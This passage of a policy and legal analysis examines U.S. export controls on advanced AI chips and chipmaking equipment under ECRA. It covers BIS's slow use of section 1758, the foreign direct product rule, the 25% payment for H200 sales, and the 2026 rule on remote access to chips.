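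As of December 2026, BIS's list includes no section 1758 controls from 2025 or 2026. In August 2026 the White House published a new list of critical and emerging technologies, again with 14 broad categories, including semiconductors, quantum information technologies, and "super intelligence" and autonomy. Exporters don't need a license just because a technology falls into one of these categories.

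### The dispute over pace

Some members of Congress complained early on that BIS was moving too slowly and leaving CFIUS without a proper list of technologies to protect. In *Unfinished Business* (June 2021), Emma Rafaelof, an analyst at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also found a significant delay and a lack of clarity about the process and method. Commerce had "to date, failed to carry out its responsibilities," according to a passage quoted in Reuters' *US agency not doing its job to halt tech to China's military*.

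The harm to CFIUS is less clear. Trade lawyers interviewed by Export Compliance Daily (2021) said the committee was still catching deals that investors hadn't reported, especially in semiconductors. The existing definition of critical technologies already covered many technologies, so the committee had some guidance even without a section 1758 list.

In a December 2023 report under its Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, the House Foreign Affairs Committee blamed BIS's culture. It quoted former Trump administration officials, one of whom thought BIS saw itself more as an export promotion agency than as a security regulator. The report also complained that section 1758 had produced "zero foundational technology controls." The count was zero partly because BIS had stopped labeling technologies "foundational" in 2022. But the complaint had some merit, because the August 2020 notice had named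 chipmaking equipment as a possible foundational technology, and BIS never controlled any such equipment under section 1758.

BIS blamed part of the delay on the pandemic. Jeremy Pelter, then its acting head, said in September 2021 that Wassenaar and other groups had canceled their 2020 activities (Export Compliance Daily, 2021). Officials had therefore lost the hallway conversations in which they used to settle a lot of business, he said. Pelter added that BIS was working with smaller groups of partners when the established groups couldn't achieve its aims.

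The stronger case for going slowly is that unilateral controls can shift sales to foreign competitors. Persuading other governments to join takes time, and they can't always match American controls even if they want to. In *Kevin Wolf Testimony* (2021), the former Commerce official pointed out that almost no other country had broad legal authority to use export controls for purposes beyond traditional nonproliferation.

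BIS's preference for multilateral controls best explains the record. Of the 47 controls, 46 came through Wassenaar or the Australia Group, and BIS let the other lapse after Wassenaar failed to agree on it. BIS adopted 32 controls in 2020 and only ten in the following four years. The pandemic may have caused some delay in 2021, but it doesn't explain the later slowdown. Neither does the trouble with definitions, because BIS stopped distinguishing emerging from foundational technologies in May 2022 and has adopted only nine controls since then.

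Section 1758 didn't require BIS to wait for other governments, so the critics are right that BIS could have moved faster. A culture of promoting exports may have contributed to its caution in the early years, but it explains the later period less well, because BIS was then imposing much broader controls on chips and quantum computers under its general powers. Those powers are also more convenient, because BIS can use them without a comment period and the State Department doesn't have to propose each technology to a multilateral group. BIS can still bring a technology within CFIUS's jurisdiction by controlling it for regional stability, one of the grounds it used in September 2024.

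## How these powers support the controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools

The controls on AI chips rest on a few short, general provisions of ECRA. Section 1753 contains the basic power to control exports and some activities by Americans. Section 1754 lets Commerce keep a control list, require licenses and take any other necessary action that the law doesn't prohibit. Section 1762(a) exempts the resulting rules from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delay before they take effect.

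### Why BIS avoided section 1758

BIS issued its first broad chip controls in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It cited ECRA as a whole for most of the rule, part of section 1753 for the limits on Americans' activities, and section 1762 for skipping the comment period. In its January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 chip, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS was more specific, citing sections 1753, 1754(a) and 1762(a). It also cited section 1753 in April 2026, when it gave chip designers more time to apply for approved status.

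In the October 2022 rule, BIS said it hadn't used section 1758 for the tools because it considered the need too urgent to wait for the comment period. The tool controls took effect on October 7, six days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register, and the rest were in effect by October 21. The public had until December 12 to comment on controls already in force.

BIS probably had reasons besides urgency to use its general powers. Section 1758 is about identifying particular technologies, but BIS also wanted to control ordinary goods going to certain factories, the work of American engineers, and chips that foreign companies make abroad. The general powers cover all of these. They also let BIS loosen a control as quickly as it can tighten one. When BIS relaxed its policy on the H200, it used the same exemption and issued a final rule without asking for comments.

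### What the October 2022 rule did

BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. China was also deliberately combining its civilian and military industries, so an exporter often couldn't tell whether a customer was civilian or military. BIS therefore tried to limit China's overall access to advanced chips and the means of making them.

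It added new entries to the Commerce Control List for high-performance chips (3A090), computers and components containing them (4A090), and certain advanced chipmaking equipment (3B090). Exporters now needed a license to send any of these to China, and BIS usually reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. BIS promised case-by-case review for chipmaking items going to Chinese factories owned by companies from the United States or a group of mostly allied countries. BIS also left deemed exports out of the new license requirement, so it didn't require American chip companies to get new licenses for their Chinese engineers. BIS expected about 1,700 more license applications a year, about 1,600 of them for the chips and computers.

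A chip factory also needs a lot of ordinary equipment that isn't on the control list. The rule's end-use controls therefore cover anything subject to the EAR, including unlisted (EAR99) goods, if the exporter knows it will help develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. A similar control covers certain items for Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations per second) at double precision, or 200 petaflops at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet.

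BIS can also tell a company, even by phone, that it needs a license for a particular customer, as long as written notice follows within two working days. BIS can easily withdraw these notices. In 2025 it told makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses for sales to China, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July of that year, BIS dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies.

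The limits on Americans' activities rely on the broadest reading of the statute. ECRA requires such limits mainly for activities related to weapons of mass destruction. BIS reasoned that advanced chips could contribute to these weapons and that Americans working with Chinese chipmakers often couldn't know whether they would. It therefore required Americans to get a license before helping to make advanced chips in China, even if they couldn't determine what the chips were for. An American engineer might need a license to service a Japanese machine in a Chinese factory, although the machine itself is outside U.S. jurisdiction. This reasoning is hard to challenge because actions under ECRA are exempt from ordinary judicial review.

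### Reaching chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule limited to shipments from the United States would not cover most of them. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which it revised in 2020 to restrict supplies to Huawei.

The older version mainly covered foreign products that BIS controlled for national security reasons, and depended on the destination country. In May 2020, in *Export Administration Regulations: Amendments to General Prohibition Three* (2020), BIS added a version that depends on the customer. Suppose Huawei designs a phone processor and pays a factory in Taiwan to make it. If the factory needs an etching machine built with certain American technology to make the chip, the chip is subject to the EAR even if it contains no American parts, and the factory needs a license to send it to Huawei. Testing equipment also counts, and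 machines built outside the United States can too.

The May version applied to chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy another company's standard chips. BIS closed this gap three months later with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The revised rule also applied when Huawei was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user, or when the chip would go into a Huawei product.

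In October 2022 BIS extended this approach from one company to all of China. One new version of the rule covers advanced chips and computers going to anyone in China, and another covers parts for Chinese supercomputers. A third covers a wide range of foreign products for 28 organizations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology, several supercomputing centers and the surveillance company SenseTime. BIS explained that conventional controls would have had little effect because foreign factories made many supercomputer parts with American technology.

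The rule also applies to some Chinese chip designs exported from China. If a company in Shanghai uses American software to design an advanced AI chip, it needs a U.S. license to send the design to a factory in Taiwan. BIS has little direct power over the Shanghai company, but it can punish the factory for using a design that the factory knows was exported without the required license.

### Closing gaps, 2023 to 2025

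Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits by making slightly weaker chips for China. The A800 and H800 exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, which kept them below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS controlled both chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. The new test was based on a chip's total processing performance, a measure of its computing power, and its performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20.

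In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List. In January 2025 it issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved its designer.

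### The H200 and the 25% payment

The second Trump administration began to allow some of these sales in exchange for a share of the proceeds. In August 2025 BIS approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable AMD chip to China, with 15% of the proceeds going to the U.S. government. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there in return for 25%.

The government implemented the H200 deal in two parts. On January 14, 2026, the President imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him adjust imports that threaten national security. The next day, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 in total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes per second in memory bandwidth. Exporters have to certify that the sales won't delay American orders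 and that shipments of the chip to China won't exceed half of what they ship to American customers. A laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from every shipment.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, and chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. An exporter who wants the easier review therefore has to bring the chips into the United States first, where the government collects the tariff.

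The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (March 2026) examines three possible objections. One is based on ECRA's ban on fees "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. Critics can argue that the tariff is such a fee because it came with the licensing change and exempts most or all chips for use in the United States. Defenders can reply that it might still apply to some chips that stay in the country, and that an exporter could avoid it by making the chips in the United States. Congressional researchers found no court decision interpreting the ban.

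The other objections concern the tariff itself. Section 232 allows the President to adjust imports, but here the government seems to have required the imports so that it could tax them. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. The Supreme Court has allowed charges that pay for a government service, but a charge based on the value of the goods is harder to defend as a fee for a service. In the tariff's defense, the government collects the money when the chips enter the country, and courts have traditionally given presidents some leeway under Section 232.

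The CRS analysis doesn't say who would win. The critics have a strong case about the tariff's purpose, since it is hard to see why else these chips would pass through the United States. Their case on ECRA's wording is less certain, because a court could read the ban as covering only the cost of applying for a license, and an importer owes the tariff whether or not BIS approves one.

A court may never rule on whether the deal violates ECRA's ban. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because they could lose their licenses if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders did sue in Delaware in January 2026, citing the ban, but they asked for access to company records and didn't try to stop the deal. As of March 2026, the main check was Congress. One bill there, H.R. 6875, would generally prohibit licenses for exporting certain chips to China unless Congress approved them by joint resolution.

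### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may be able to rent time on one in another country. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Biden administration tried to limit this access in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for close allies and limits on how much computing power most other countries could buy.

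The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which created doubt about chip sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China. About a year later, Commerce issued guidance saying it would enforce license requirements for those sales, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. It was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the meantime, and the guidance didn't require data centers to stop using them.

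On November 19, 2026, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and replaced it with narrower controls in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS still controls the chips and doesn't treat computing time as an export. A seller now needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. BIS reviews these applications case by case. Online retailers and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems without triggering the license requirement.

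The threshold for a large amount is 12 million in total processing performance. Reaching it would take more than 570 of the most powerful chips eligible for the January policy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to linked data centers, so operators can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work among several sites.

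The most contentious part of the rule concerns chips already in place. If a data center in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents most of them to a Chinese company, it needs a license for the change of use, even though the chips haven't moved. BIS gave data centers already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. The connection to ECRA is weaker here than in an ordinary sale because the chips stay where they are and different people log in to use them.

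The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS also reduced the ways a chip factory can show that a chip from designers in certain countries isn't a controlled data-center chip. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is odd because Commerce administers the regulations.

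Congress doesn't appear to have amended ECRA to cover remote access. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Voluntary reporting wouldn't settle whether BIS can license computing services directly. The November rule avoids that question overseas by controlling the chips. But a company that rents out chips already in Virginia hasn't exported them, so the rule seems not to cover that business.

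### Evasion, allies and lost sales

Chinese companies have found many ways around the controls, some of them legal. Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese government consortium in 2020. BIS never listed Honor, so Honor could work with American suppliers again. ChangXin Memory Technologies, a leader in China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, was also still unlisted in September 2025, when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the controls, so it could buy American chipmaking tools that a listed company would have needed a license for.

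Other cases involved violations. Cadence, the design-software company that BIS fined in 2025, sold its tools to the National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021, although BIS listed the university in 2015. In May 2025 BIS concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of U.S. controls. These cases don't show how much has got through in total, and BIS has had trouble inspecting customers in China. Many of the controls also depend on what the seller knows, which makes it harder to hold a company responsible if its customer lied.

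BIS also depends on allied governments. The United States has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment closer to its own, but differences in rules and licensing remain. The foreign direct product rule can cover some of the gap, but only where a foreign company relies on American technology, and it can cause friction with allies. The December 2024 memory controls affected South Korean companies operating in China, and in September 2025 BIS announced that Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories there would lose their exemption from individual licenses at the end of the year.

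Chip companies and other critics argue that the controls reduce American firms' sales and push China to build its own industry, and they would prefer Chinese companies to remain dependent on American chips. The controls do harm American firms, and China has retaliated with limits on gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets and an antitrust case against Nvidia. But China's drive for self-sufficiency began well before the controls. Its 2014 plan aimed for a world-leading chip industry by 2030, and China has often restricted foreign companies once its own could compete.

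China's response to the H20 also weakens the argument about lost sales. After the United States approved the chip, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Lifting a control doesn't guarantee a sale if Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. China has reportedly pressed much harder for access to high-bandwidth memory, which suggests its chipmakers still can't easily replace it.
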